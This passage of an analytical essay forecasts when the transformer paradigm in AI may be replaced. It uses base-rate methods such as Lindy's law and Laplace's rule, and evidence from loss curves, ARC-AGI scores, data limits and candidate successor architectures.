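which is very close to 1/(Kt) once Kt is large. The chance of lasting t more years after a years is S(a + t)/S(a), and this comes to a/(a + t), as before. The paradigm does not have to become any stronger with age. Nine years of survival simply make the high values of k less believable. Ord adds that the result depends on allowing k to be arbitrarily close to zero. A forecaster who was sure that the yearly chance of a shift was at least 5%, for instance, would have to give up most of the long tail beyond 27 years.

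Alexander's figures are for the invention of the next paradigm, which would become dominant only later. Adding a five-year adoption lag to the median of nine years gives 14. But one could also measure from dominance to dominance. If transformers became dominant in 2022, they have been dominant for only four years, so the median time until something else is dominant is four years, with a 43% chance within three. The two calculations use the same facts about AI, but their medians differ by ten years because Lindy's law relies only on the paradigm's age, and the result depends on whether that age is counted from invention or from dominance.

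Dating the transformer to 2017 also assumes that nothing equally important has appeared since. Schneider's survey supports this up to 2024, since it found many small improvements but no breakthrough that led to much better leaderboard results. However, a paper that few people have noticed may already describe the next paradigm.

### Counting several shifts

A longer record should be a better guide than a single date. The classic method for turning a record into a probability is Laplace's rule of succession, from the early nineteenth century. If an experiment has succeeded S times in N trials, the rule gives (S + 1)/(N + 2) as the chance of success in the next trial. But time has no natural division into trials, and the choice of trial length changes the result. *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) gives the example of a region that has gone ten years without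 an earthquake. A seismologist who treats the decade as one trial gets a 2/3 chance that the next decade will also be quiet. One who treats it as ten yearly trials gets 11/21, or about 52%.

Their solution is to treat shifts as random events that arrive at an average rate of λ a year. The chance of no shift in t years is then e^(−λt), but λ is unknown. Sevilla and Erdil start by weighting each possible rate in proportion to 1/λ, because this is the only weighting that stays the same whether one measures time in days or decades. After n shifts in T years, the weight on each rate becomes proportional to λ^(n−1) × e^(−λT). Averaging e^(−λt) with these weights gives

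P(no shift in the next t years) = (T / (T + t))^n

If the record begins with a shift and contains no others, then n is 1, T is the age of the paradigm, and the formula becomes Lindy's law.

If deep learning in 2010 and the transformer in 2017 count as shifts of the same kind, there have been two in 16 years, and the chance of another within three years is 1 − (16/19)², or 29%, slightly more than Alexander's 25%. If only shifts as large as deep learning count, and the first was the arrival of neural networks in 1957, there have been two in 69 years, and the chance of a third within five years is 1 − (69/74)², or 13%. Lindy's law gave 24% for the same event. The new estimate is lower because it includes the 53 years between 1957 and 2010, which are good evidence that such large shifts are rare. Alexander's calculation leaves them out because it starts in 2010.

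The table applies the formula to several lists, starting each record at its first shift. For Dhar's list, that is about 1968.

| Shifts counted | Number and period | Within 3 years | Within 5 years | Within 10 years | Median wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer only | 1 in 9 years | 25% | 36% | 53% | 9 years |
| Deep learning only | 1 in 16 years | 16% | 24% | 38% | 16 years |
| Deep learning, transformer | 2 in 16 years | 29% | 42% | 62% | 7 years |
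| Neural networks, deep learning | 2 in 69 years | 8% | 13% | 24% | 29 years |
| Dhar's four paradigms | 4 in 58 years | 18% | 28% | 47% | 11 years |
| Hao's six techniques | 6 in 69 years | 23% | 34% | 56% | 8 years |

The median wait ranges from seven to 29 years. Adding a recent landmark increases n without lengthening the record, so the next shift seems closer. Going further back to include a rare, very large event lengthens T by decades but adds only one to n, so the next shift seems more distant. Most of the variation comes from asking about shifts of different sizes, since a change as large as deep learning should take longer to arrive than one as large as the transformer. But some of it is accidental, because the formula uses only the number of shifts and the length of the record, and ignores what the shifts were and how they were spaced. Alexander's complete list also has six items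 and begins in the 1950s, so it would give the same probabilities as Hao's, although after the first neural networks the two lists have little in common except the return of neural networks around 2010.

Even with an agreed list of shifts, the exponent is somewhat uncertain. If the record starts with a shift, strictly that shift should not count, because the record was bound to include it and so it is not evidence about the rate. Sevilla and Erdil also recommend adding one imaginary event, so that the formula still works when nothing has happened yet. The two adjustments cancel out, and the exponent is n. If the forecaster chose the period for some other reason, such as the founding of a field, only the imaginary event is added, and the exponent is n + 1. In their example of earthquakes in Chile, Sevilla and Erdil leave out the imaginary event when there are several real ones, which makes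 the exponent n − 1. For two shifts in 16 years, the chance of another within three years is 29% with an exponent of n, 40% with n + 1, and 16% with n − 1. The choice would hardly matter with a hundred shifts on record, but AI has had only a handful.

Dhar's four shifts are the most suitable record for estimating when a different paradigm will be dominant, because he counted changes in what most of the field was doing. They give a chance of a little under one in five within three years and about even odds within 11 years. These numbers are a reasonable starting point if the forecaster is willing to revise them substantially.

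### The Pareto assumption

Lindy's law assumes that lifespans follow a particular curve, the Pareto distribution, in which the chance of surviving falls as a power of time:

P(lasts at least t more years) = (a / (a + t))^α

Alexander's figures use an exponent α of 1, a choice he acknowledges has little support. From this he calculates a 22% chance that the rapid progress since 2019 will last less than another two years, but he then says he doesn't know what a Pareto distribution means in the case of AI.

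Ord shows that people who cite Lindy's law often mean different things by it. If the median remaining life always equals the age, the exponent α is 1. If the average does, which is how Mandelbrot stated the law, α is 2. Both cannot be true, because the average is infinite when α is 1. Nassim Taleb, who popularized the law, has proposed a mechanism in which a thing's robustness drifts at random until it falls below some minimum. This mechanism gives an α of one half.

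| Exponent | What produces it | Median wait for a nine-year-old paradigm | Chance of a shift within 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| ½ | Robustness that drifts at random | 27 years | 13% |
| 1 | Median remaining life equals age | 9 years | 25% |
| 2 | Average remaining life equals age | 3.7 years | 44% |

*Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes the common complaint that Laplace's rule treats events as independent, although improving technology presumably makes an advance in AI more likely every year. Ord's analysis can partly account for this. If the yearly chance of a shift grows in proportion to the paradigm's age, but its initial size is unknown, the result is again a Pareto distribution, but now with an exponent of 2. Steady growth in research effort could therefore raise the chance of a shift within three years from 25% to 44%. If the yearly chance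 grew exponentially, the survival curve would fall too fast for any version of Lindy's law, and the paradigm's past survival would no longer be a reason to expect a longer future.

The LessWrong author also points out that Laplace's rule tends to overestimate the chance of things that have never happened, because it gives them a 50% chance in the first period. Sevilla and Erdil concede that their version has the same fault, and that it performs worst when there is good reason to expect a long wait but the record is short. A forecaster with one shift and nine years of data is close to this situation, and the imaginary event then counts as much toward the estimate as the real one.

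### Landmarks chosen in hindsight

Any list of past shifts made in 2026 would include the transformer, but people left it out even after it had appeared. Hao's article covers abstracts up to November 2018, 17 months after the transformer paper, but never mentions the transformer. The newest trend Hao found was reinforcement learning, which had surged after DeepMind's AlphaGo beat professional Go players. A forecaster applying Lindy's law in January 2019 would probably have started from AlphaGo in 2015 or AlexNet in 2012, because those looked like the latest landmarks.

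The same thing may be happening now. Suppose historians in 2040 decide that the important change was the arrival of reasoning models in 2024. They would then consider the paradigm two years old in 2026, with a median remaining life of two years and a 60% chance of a successor within three. Forecasters today cannot rule this out, because the importance of a change depends on what people later build on it. Written resolution criteria help, since forecasters can at least check which past changes would have met them. Under the criteria proposed earlier, reasoning models extend the existing paradigm and do not reset its age, however important they turn out to be.

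Hao's article also contains a forecast that can now be checked. Domingos expected the 2020s to be like earlier decades, and the article concluded that "the era of deep learning may soon come to an end". In January 2019 the deep learning boom was about six years old, so Lindy's law would have given it a 57% chance of ending within eight years. A base rate of six techniques in 62 years would have given 52%. Domingos's forecast was consistent with these estimates, yet nearly eight years later deep learning is more dominant than ever. One miss at slightly better than even odds is no reason to reject the method, but it does show that an average of one new technique per decade is a weak guide to any particular decade. The result also depends on how broadly a technique is defined, because within deep learning, the recurrent networks of 2016 had almost vanished from new language papers by 2022.

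Gott's derivation also requires that the question be asked at a random moment, and the timing is not entirely random. In 2017, when hardly anyone used the transformer, people rarely asked how long it would last. They began to ask once it was widely used and critics had started looking for its limits. The formula a/(a + t) overstates the time that remains if interest tends to peak late in a paradigm's life, and understates it if people tend to ask as soon as a method becomes famous. I know of no record long enough to show which is the case.

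### When knowledge should replace ignorance

Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, attacks the derivation itself. Caves, a physicist, accepts that half of all things in progress are in the first half of their lives, but calls this trivial. It holds for a thing picked at random whose age one does not yet know. Once one learns the age, the right calculation is

P(lasts at least t more years) = Π(a + t) / Π(a)

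where Π(x) is the chance, judged in advance, that a thing of this kind lasts at least x years. This agrees with Gott's formula only if Π(x) falls in proportion to 1/x, and nothing about random moments guarantees that it does.

Caves made the point by offering Gott a bet. In 1999 he collected the ages of 24 dogs belonging to people in his university department. By Gott's rule, each dog had an even chance of living to twice its current age. Caves picked the six that were over ten years old and offered to bet Gott $1,000 on each that it would not live that long, at odds of two to one in Gott's favour. Gott declined, saying that he did not bet and that the rule applied only to a dog chosen at random from the whole list. By 2008 all six dogs had died, and Caves would have won every bet.

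Gott's rule has done better in his own tests. Of the 44 plays running in New York theatres on the day his paper appeared in 1993, 42 had closed by 2016, all within his 95% confidence range. Of 313 world leaders then in office, 94% left within the range. But the range for remaining life runs from 1/39 of the current age to 39 times that age, which for the transformer means anything from 12 weeks to 351 years. Ord explains that a rule can pass such tests and still be of little use. If someone guessed, in each year of every person's life, that the person's remaining years would equal their current age, half the guesses would be too high and half too low. Most would also be badly wrong, since the rule would predict a few more months for an infant and another seventy years for a pensioner.

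A little knowledge can improve the estimate considerably. In 1996 Gott applied the rule to the Chicago White Sox, who had not won baseball's World Series since 1917, and estimated about a 10% chance that they would win by 2005. Caves notes that assuming each of the 30 major-league clubs had an equal chance every year would have raised the estimate to 26%. The White Sox won in 2005. Caves concludes that Gott's rule is the best available guide only when one can't identify any natural time scale, and that human institutions usually have several.

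A leading AI model takes weeks or months to train, so a company could hardly replace its whole approach any faster. New chips and data centres take years to plan and build, which would slow any shift that depended on them. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that developers will run out of high-quality text later this decade. All of this makes a shift within the next few months less likely than Lindy's law implies, but unlike a dog, a paradigm has no known maximum lifespan.

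A limit on performance could serve the same purpose. Alexander's example is aircraft speed records, which rose through several generations of engine until ramjets reached about 3,500 kilometres an hour. A good engineer could have calculated that maximum in advance. Theory does not supply a comparable figure for pretrained transformers. Genewein and colleagues compare them with AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an intelligent agent, which considers every computable explanation of its surroundings and gives more weight to simpler ones. No computer can run AIXI, but training a huge network to predict many kinds of data can be seen as roughly approximating how AIXI predicts. Planning and decision-making would still have to be added. The comparison lends some support to the view that the current paradigm could go very far without meeting a fundamental obstacle, though Genewein and colleagues describe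 the arguments as neither complete nor conclusive. The theory therefore can't be used to set a date by which the approach must fail, or to rule out failure.

Alexander agrees that understanding the mechanism, where possible, is better than relying on Lindy's law. An epidemiologist who knows how fast a disease spreads and how many people can still catch it doesn't need to guess from the age of the outbreak. But he asks people who reject Lindy's law as the default to explain their alternative. If they are modelling the process, they should describe their model, say whether it includes basics such as the growth of data centres and the speed of algorithmic progress, and explain where it differs from existing models. If they are treating AI as a black box, they should explain why they don't start from Lindy's law. He was answering people who expected progress to level off, but the same questions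 apply to anyone confident that transformers will be gone in two years or will last for thirty.

That demand is fair but slightly too strong. The dog owners in Caves's department could reject Gott's rule without producing a life table, because they knew roughly how long dogs live. Likewise, someone who knows a few relevant facts about AI can move away from the base rate without a complete model. But they cannot reasonably use those facts to dismiss the base rate and then replace it with a confident date.

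Alexander's explanation of why paradigms shift makes Lindy's law less relevant than his estimate suggests. He argues that companies will not risk a new paradigm while larger transformers keep getting better, and that if scaling fails, they will spend a few months trying the alternatives they already have until one works. If he is right, the date of the next shift depends mainly on when scaling stops producing better models, and the transformer's age is a poor substitute for direct evidence about that.

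## Signs that the current approach is running out

If companies will keep the transformer until scaling fails, forecasters need to know what failure would look like. Philosophers of science have described how a research approach behaves near its end, and some of the signs they describe can be measured in AI. So far, most warnings based on these measurements have been false alarms.

### Kuhn's symptoms and Lakatos's test

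In the eighth chapter of his book, Kuhn listed the symptoms of a field in crisis. Researchers produce competing versions of the paradigm, become willing to try anything, openly express discontent, turn to philosophy, and debate fundamentals.

Surveys could measure researchers' discontent with the current approach, but the results would be hard to interpret because discontent has been common in AI for years. When Marcus and Scott Alexander argued about language models in 2022, Marcus put the chance that AI needed a paradigm shift at 90%, and Alexander, who was defending scaling, put it at 60%. Four years of rapid progress within the paradigm followed. The number of competing versions of the approach is no easier to interpret, because a rich and growing field also produces many variants of its method.

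The philosopher Imre Lakatos offered a test in 1970 that depends less on researchers' mood. He described a research programme as a hard core of assumptions that its members refuse to give up, surrounded by a protective belt of assumptions they adjust when something goes wrong. A programme is progressive if the adjustments lead to new predictions and some of these come true, and degenerating if the adjustments only explain failures after the event.

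When Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers proposed that an unknown planet was pulling on it, and in 1846 they found Neptune close to where the calculations had put it. They explained Mercury's deviations the same way and searched for decades for a planet they called Vulcan. It did not exist, and Einstein's new theory of gravity explained Mercury's orbit in 1915. In 1860, nobody could have told from the deviations alone whether the cause was an unknown planet or a flaw in Newton's theory.

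In AI the hard core is the large pretrained transformer, and the protective belt includes reasoning training, tools and external memory. Lakatos's test then counts the predictions that researchers made in advance and that came true. Scaling laws predict loss well, but they predict little about abilities. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a post in which the AI critic Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. OpenAI now expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70 on its own test, a level its released models have not reached. This is the kind of prediction Lakatos's test requires, but it is too vague to score.

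Lakatos also set no limit on how long a programme could degenerate before researchers should abandon it. He accepted that a degenerating programme could recover and that it might be reasonable to stay with one. Paul Feyerabend objected that without a time limit, the test doesn't help researchers decide what to do. The same objection applies to using the test for forecasting.

### Loss against the scaling law

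The most direct sign that the approach is running out would be new models repeatedly having a higher loss than a scaling law predicted. The four training runs that Magic published are an example of how to check this. In the formula L = E + A × C^(−α), where L is loss, C is computation and the other three terms are constants, the improvement from each tenfold increase in computation should be a fixed fraction of the previous one. Magic's first two improvements were 0.024 and 0.020, so the third should have been about 0.017, bringing the loss to 0.185. The actual loss was 0.194. This is only weak evidence, because three points are barely enough to determine the formula's three constants and each increase in computation was only roughly tenfold.

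OpenAI's data from November 2026 cover more models. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91, and a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. These losses use natural logarithms, as Raschka explains, so a loss of ℓ means that the model gave the correct next token a typical probability of e^(−ℓ). That probability was 37% for GPT-3.5, 40% for GPT-4, and 47% for the model with the mathematics results. It would be about 50% at the level where OpenAI expects the next large change.

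Cotra and Denain get the sevenfold acceleration by fitting two straight lines to the points and estimating where they meet as part of the fit, which gives February 2026. They excluded OpenAI's unreleased internal model. Other fitting methods give accelerations from fourfold to tenfold, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report on METR's work.

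A scaling law does not predict such an acceleration. If effective computation grows by a factor g every year, the formula gives

yearly fall in loss ≈ α × ln(g) × (L − E)

The gap between the loss L and its floor E shrinks as models improve, so steady growth in computation should make the loss fall more and more slowly. For the loss to fall seven times faster, ln(g) would have to rise at least sevenfold, where g is the yearly growth factor of effective computation. If g was 10 before 2026, it would now have to be more than ten million. Nobody's spending has grown that fast, so something else must explain most of the change.

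The most likely explanation for the faster fall in OpenAI's loss in 2026 is that the company was catching up. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a series of LessWrong comments, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from about March 2026 in similar terms. If this is right, OpenAI's earlier progress was unusually slow, and its recent gains include some that should have come sooner. Anthropic's loss curve, published on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), fits this explanation. METR thinks that Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, but the speedup is less clear, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling while OpenAI's was nearly flat. The two companies used different test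 data, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable.

Part of the change may also come from how OpenAI measured it. The test consists of OpenAI's own code, so training on more code would lower this loss without improving predictions of other text. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects an artifact, and that OpenAI admits the test set is small. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Packing more text into each token makes tokens harder to predict, which could hide some of the progress made in 2024 but would not explain a break in 2026.

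Raschka would like to see the same chart with training computation on the horizontal axis instead of the date. Only that version would test the scaling law. An exhausted method's loss could keep falling over time as long as companies kept spending more on it.

Even with these doubts, the reading in late 2026 gives no sign that pretraining is exhausted. But if the catch-up explanation is right, OpenAI's loss will fall more slowly once the backlog is used up, perhaps in 2027, and people may mistake this return to the normal rate for a sign that pretraining has reached its limit.

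This indicator has already given one serious false alarm. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's base models hardly improved between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5.2 in December 2025. Anyone looking only at the loss would have concluded that the approach had stalled. But Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale, rose from 126 for GPT-4 to 153 for GPT-5.2. The best score on the index rose by 6 points a year before OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September 2024, and has risen by 14 a year since. Most of OpenAI's progress in those years came from reinforcement learning, which a base model's loss does not reflect.

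In 2026, loss fell much faster than before, but the best score on Epoch's index kept rising at nearly the same rate, about 15 points a year. It went from 155 in December 2025 to 162 in June. METR's index shows no break in trend either. In a research note of 5 December that Techkoll summarizes, METR suggests that models also differ in how well they use a long output, and that this skill can improve while loss stays the same.

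In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov tried to measure how much progress the loss does not capture. Among reasoning models with downloadable weights, scores on Epoch's index rose over time even when the base models had equal loss. They rose 52% as fast as the best scores for such models overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%), so about half of the progress did not show up in the loss. Ivanov is unsure whether this holds for the leading closed models.

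Companies also seem to get such gains at different times. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), nostalgebraist observes that progress on Epoch's index roughly doubled in speed once for each company, in 2024 for OpenAI and in late 2025 for Anthropic. Anthropic may have sped up later because it adopted large-scale reasoning training later. If so, each extension of the paradigm speeds a company up only once, and a forecaster who follows one company could mistake the wait between two extensions for the end of the paradigm.

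### Tasks that resist scale

Another possible sign is that larger models still fail at tasks people find easy. The best-known examples are the ARC-AGI tests, which François Chollet designed to measure how well a system handles problems it has never seen. In ARC-AGI-2, the system works out the rule behind a visual puzzle from a few examples. ARC-AGI-3 consists of turn-based games with no instructions, so the player has to discover both the rules and the goal. People can solve all of the games.

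Low scores on ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 at first looked like strong evidence against the paradigm. In their 2025 paper on ARC-AGI-2, Chollet and colleagues reported that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 3%. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, the leading models scored under 1%. Less than six months later, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the model scored 62.7% with one setup and 99.9% with another. Faisal (2026) gives the latest results in *ARC Prize 2026*.

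| Test | System and date | Setup | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | o3, May 2025 | ARC Prize's own testing | 3% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Contest winner, 2025 | Offline, limited hardware | 24.03% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Contest winner, 2026 | Offline, limited hardware | 91.25% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Leading models, March 2026 | ARC Prize's own testing | Under 1% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Standard / provider adapter | 62.7% / 99.9% |
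| ARC-AGI-3 | Gemini 4 Argon, 2026 | Standard / provider adapter | 49.8% / 97.5% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | Standard / provider adapter | 70.3% / 100% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026 | Standard | 81.2% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Contest winner, 2026 | Offline, limited hardware | 72.56% |

Under the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The provider adapter also preserves the model's internal reasoning between moves and compresses long histories to fit in its context window. With medium reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra scored 38.6% under the standard setup and 98.4% with the adapter, which cost less than half as much.

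OpenAI had found the same effect in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model had got past the first level. With retained reasoning and compression turned on, GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels. The earlier failures were largely failures of memory, though they had looked like failures of reasoning.

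*Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) credits the software around the model. This is half right, because the adapter preserves reasoning that the model has produced and adds no knowledge of the games. The best score under the standard setup has also risen, from 62.7% in September to 81.2%, so the models themselves have improved. The standard setup is fairer for comparing companies, but the adapter result matters more for judging whether the paradigm can do a task at all, because this kind of memory is an extension of the paradigm.

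A near-zero score on a new test at launch is weak evidence about the paradigm, because test designers look for tasks that current models fail. ARC Prize plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas. People with almost any view of the transformer's future should expect low scores in its first month. How long the scores stay low is more informative. If people find a test easy but the best systems still fail it after three years, with any general-purpose memory and tools allowed, that would be a much better warning sign than any ARC-AGI test has been since 2025.

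### Data limits

A model can also stop improving because there is not enough text to train it on. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted a scaling law that separates a model's size from its data:

L = E + A × N^(−α) + B × D^(−β)

N is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. If D stops growing, the last term stays the same however large the model becomes, and would permanently add to the loss. The fitted value of β was 0.28, so ten times as much text cuts that term roughly in half.

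The natural measure is the share of the world's usable text that developers have already trained on. Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2022 that developers would exhaust high-quality text before 2026. In 2024 they moved the date to between 2026 and 2032. The first date has passed, and the loss of OpenAI's models has since fallen faster than before. The estimate failed partly because developers can extend the supply of text by filtering low-quality text, training on the same passage several times, and having models generate new exercises whose answers a program can check. Astral Codex Ten observes that researchers keep overcoming data shortages by finding new ways to generate data, but that nobody knows how long they can continue.

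As of late 2026, this indicator cannot be measured directly, because leading companies do not publish how much text they use or how much of it is model-generated. The falling loss suggests that OpenAI is not yet limited by a lack of data for code. But code is a favourable case, because developers can generate more of it and test whether it runs. A shortage would probably appear first in subjects where answers cannot be checked automatically, which OpenAI's chart does not cover.

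### Learning after deployment and other lasting gaps

Some weaknesses come from the design of current systems and might persist in larger models. The clearest is that a model's weights stay fixed after release, while a person who starts a new job gets better at it for months. One could measure this gap by giving a system the same kind of work for several weeks and checking whether its results improve, but no widely used benchmark does this for that long.

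Systems already learn over a few hours without changing their weights. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a 2026 contest entry that scored 75.56% on the public ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard. Each agent tested its guesses about a game with short series of moves, then recorded in files which rules it had confirmed or ruled out and which scripts it could reuse. The files remained available when the game had grown too long for the model to read all at once. Frieder's team trained no weights on the test games. The contest's prize-winning paper took a similar approach, letting the model use code to search a full record of what it had seen and done.

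It is still unknown whether notes a model writes to a file can replace learning over months of work. The files can become too long to use, and some skills are hard to write down. Forecasters should still be cautious, because learning after deployment seemed to require a new way of training in 2022, and by 2026 these notes provide a large part of what people wanted from it.

Lists of what AI cannot do are most useful when they are fixed in advance. At the end of 2024, Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage bet on whether AI would be able to do ten tasks. On 3 September 2026, Marcus wrote in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of them. That count needs updating because AI systems have since produced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow and helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, both famous open problems. A list of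 what AI could not do in early September is already a poor guide to what it cannot do now.

### What became of earlier alarms

In March 2022 Marcus published *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, an essay about abilities that did not improve as models grew. He later cited the 442-author paper on BIG-bench, a collection of tests. The paper found that performance improved with scale on many tasks but that some would need new approaches. Marcus claimed only that scale alone would not be enough. A forecast that progress would stop would have been badly wrong, because GPT-4 appeared a year later and scores on Epoch's index have risen by 36 points since.

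Marcus repeated the claim in late 2025, after NeurIPS, the largest conference in machine learning. In *"Scale Is All You Need" is dead*, he wrote that more and more leading researchers had come to share his doubts. He cited a keynote by Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and reports that most companies were getting little return from AI. This was the open discontent Kuhn described, and it came from some of the field's most respected members at its main conference. About two months later, in METR's fit, the loss of OpenAI's models began to fall several times faster.

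Marcus can answer that the systems that got past the wall relied on reasoning training, tools and outside memory, not on scale alone. The evidence supports him for 2023 to 2025, when OpenAI's base models barely improved and nearly all the progress came from these additions. He also claims some credit for GPT-6 Astra. ARC Prize found that the model wrote down a game's mechanics as logical rules and invented its own shorthand for planning moves. Marcus, who had argued for symbolic models of this kind for nearly a decade, called the result "*extraordinarily* vindicating", though he questioned how robust the ability was.

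Marcus's reply fairly defends what he said in 2022, but it does little to help date a paradigm shift, because these additions all extend the current paradigm. He expected the symbols to come from a separate component, whereas in Astra a language model writes them. The 2026 loss data also show that pretraining could still improve models more than the discontent of late 2025 suggested. Anyone who took Marcus's criticism as a sign that transformers were about to disappear would have been wrong each time.

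METR estimates the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person. This length had been growing exponentially. Another warning came in early 2026, when a team from the Wharton School fitted several curves to the data and predicted that growth would soon level off. According to Astral Codex Ten, the next model released after their analysis was already far above the predicted path.

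The mathematics of S-shaped curves explains why such forecasts fail so easily. The usual formula is

y = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

where K is the ceiling. Early on, the curve is almost the same as the exponential K × e^(r(t − t₀)), and it falls short of it by exactly the fraction y/K. When a trend is a tenth of the way to its ceiling, it is therefore only 10% below pure exponential growth. Estimates of task length are far less precise than that. The data cannot locate the ceiling until the trend has come close to it, and until then the fitted value of K depends mostly on chance variation in the last few points.

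Forecasters in other fields have for years made the same mistake of predicting that a trend was about to level off. Every exponential trend does end, but rarely just when someone makes a forecast. Astral Codex Ten gives the examples of official forecasts of solar power, which kept predicting that installations would level off, and United Nations forecasts that falling birth rates would stabilize.

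Scores can also plateau because the test has become too easy. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are getting harder to measure. Once models can do nearly every task in a test, their scores must flatten even if their abilities keep growing. When scores level off, a forecaster should first check whether the test still contains tasks that the best model fails.

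### Why additions defeat these indicators

In each of these alarms, researchers find something that large models cannot do, critics conclude that the approach has reached its limit, and developers then add a fix while keeping the transformer. Frieder describes this well in concluding that the best scores in the ARC-AGI contest came from many separate choices about design, training and the use of the model, rather than from any single component.

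An anomaly can therefore come before either an extension or a paradigm shift, and extensions are much more common. Bayes' rule shows how little an alarm is then worth. Start from the 18% chance of a shift within three years that Dhar's list gave. Suppose that 90% of shifts follow a prominent alarm, but that 75% of three-year periods without a shift also contain one. The chance of a shift after an alarm is

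(0.18 × 0.90) / (0.18 × 0.90 + 0.82 × 0.75) = 21%

The alarm has raised the estimate by three percentage points. Three years without an alarm would be more informative and lower the estimate to 8%, but AI has had no such period since 2022. These percentages are invented, but the conclusion holds as long as false alarms are almost as common as true ones.

The loss data are stronger evidence, since companies have little reason to abandon a method that is improving quickly. If a rapid fall in loss were half as likely in the three years before a shift as at other times, seeing one would lower the estimated chance of a shift from 18% to 10%. That reduction may be too large, because a method can be replaced while it is still improving. Recurrent networks were most popular in language research in 2016, the year before the transformer appeared.

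The recurrent networks of that period also suggest a better indicator, which is whether an addition meant to fix a method's weakness works better without the method. These networks translated long sentences poorly because they had to squeeze a whole sentence into one list of numbers. Attention was first added to deal with this anomaly. It improved recurrent networks and, by the standards used here, was an extension of them. The transformer then kept attention, dropped the recurrent part and worked better still.

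Researchers counting anomalies would have missed this, because the addition had already dealt with the problem. They could have detected it by removing the core and keeping the addition. Researchers could test today's systems the same way, by shrinking the pretrained model or skipping pretraining altogether, keeping the reinforcement learning, tools and memory, and measuring how much performance drops. A large drop would mean that the additions still depend on the paradigm. If the drop shrank from year to year, that would suggest one of the additions was becoming the paradigm's replacement.

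## Signs that a replacement is arriving

Kuhn observed that scientists rarely abandon a paradigm until they have another to replace it, so a forecaster should study the transformer's possible successors as closely as its weaknesses. Researchers in 2026 are pursuing six main candidates, most of which would keep much of the current approach.

### State-space models and hybrids

Attention keeps a record of every token a model has read, so its memory grows with the text. A state-space model keeps a summary of fixed size instead. Schneider gives the underlying equations, which scientists have used for more than 60 years:

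x′(t) = A x(t) + B u(t)

y(t) = C x(t) + D u(t)

Here u is the input, y is the output, x is the running summary (the "state") and x′ is its rate of change. The matrix A determines how the old summary persists or fades, and B determines how new input enters it. S4 used a form of A that computers can handle efficiently, and in its successor, Mamba, what the summary keeps depends on the input.

The recurrent layers in recent hybrids work in a similar way. *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes one type, Gated DeltaNet, whose memory is a grid of numbers. For each token, the layer computes a key, which acts as a label, and a value, which is the content to store. It fades the whole memory slightly, changes what it had stored under that key, and adds the new value. In the paper's model, this memory takes about one megabyte per layer, however long the text is. An ordinary attention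 layer needs 485 times as much for a text of 32,000 tokens.

Recurrent layers have a fixed-size memory that fills up, so they are poor at copying long passages or finding a detail from much earlier. Transformers, which rely on attention, have trouble tracking something through many successive changes, such as the value of a variable while a program runs. Merrill and colleagues proved that a hybrid of the two can solve some problems related to running code that neither can solve alone. They then trained a hybrid with 7 billion weights and three recurrent layers, of a type called Gated DeltaNet, for every attention layer. It matched a very similar transformer on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, after 49% fewer training tokens. It was worse than the transformer at writing code at the end of pretraining, but caught up after further training.

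Several developers already use hybrids in their main models. Qwen3.5, from the Chinese company Alibaba, has the same three-to-one pattern (Raschka, *hybrid attention*). Another Chinese company, Moonshot, used a related recurrent layer in Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights. Moonshot's July announcement, Kimi (2026), ranked K3 behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol but ahead of the other models the company tested. So hybrids have come closer to the frontier than any other candidate that changes the architecture.

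### Text diffusion

Most language models write one token at a time, from left to right. A text diffusion model starts with a block of placeholder tokens and revises it over several rounds, settling some tokens and using them to help predict the rest. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini Diffusion*, such a model can correct errors as it writes, which makes it good at editing.

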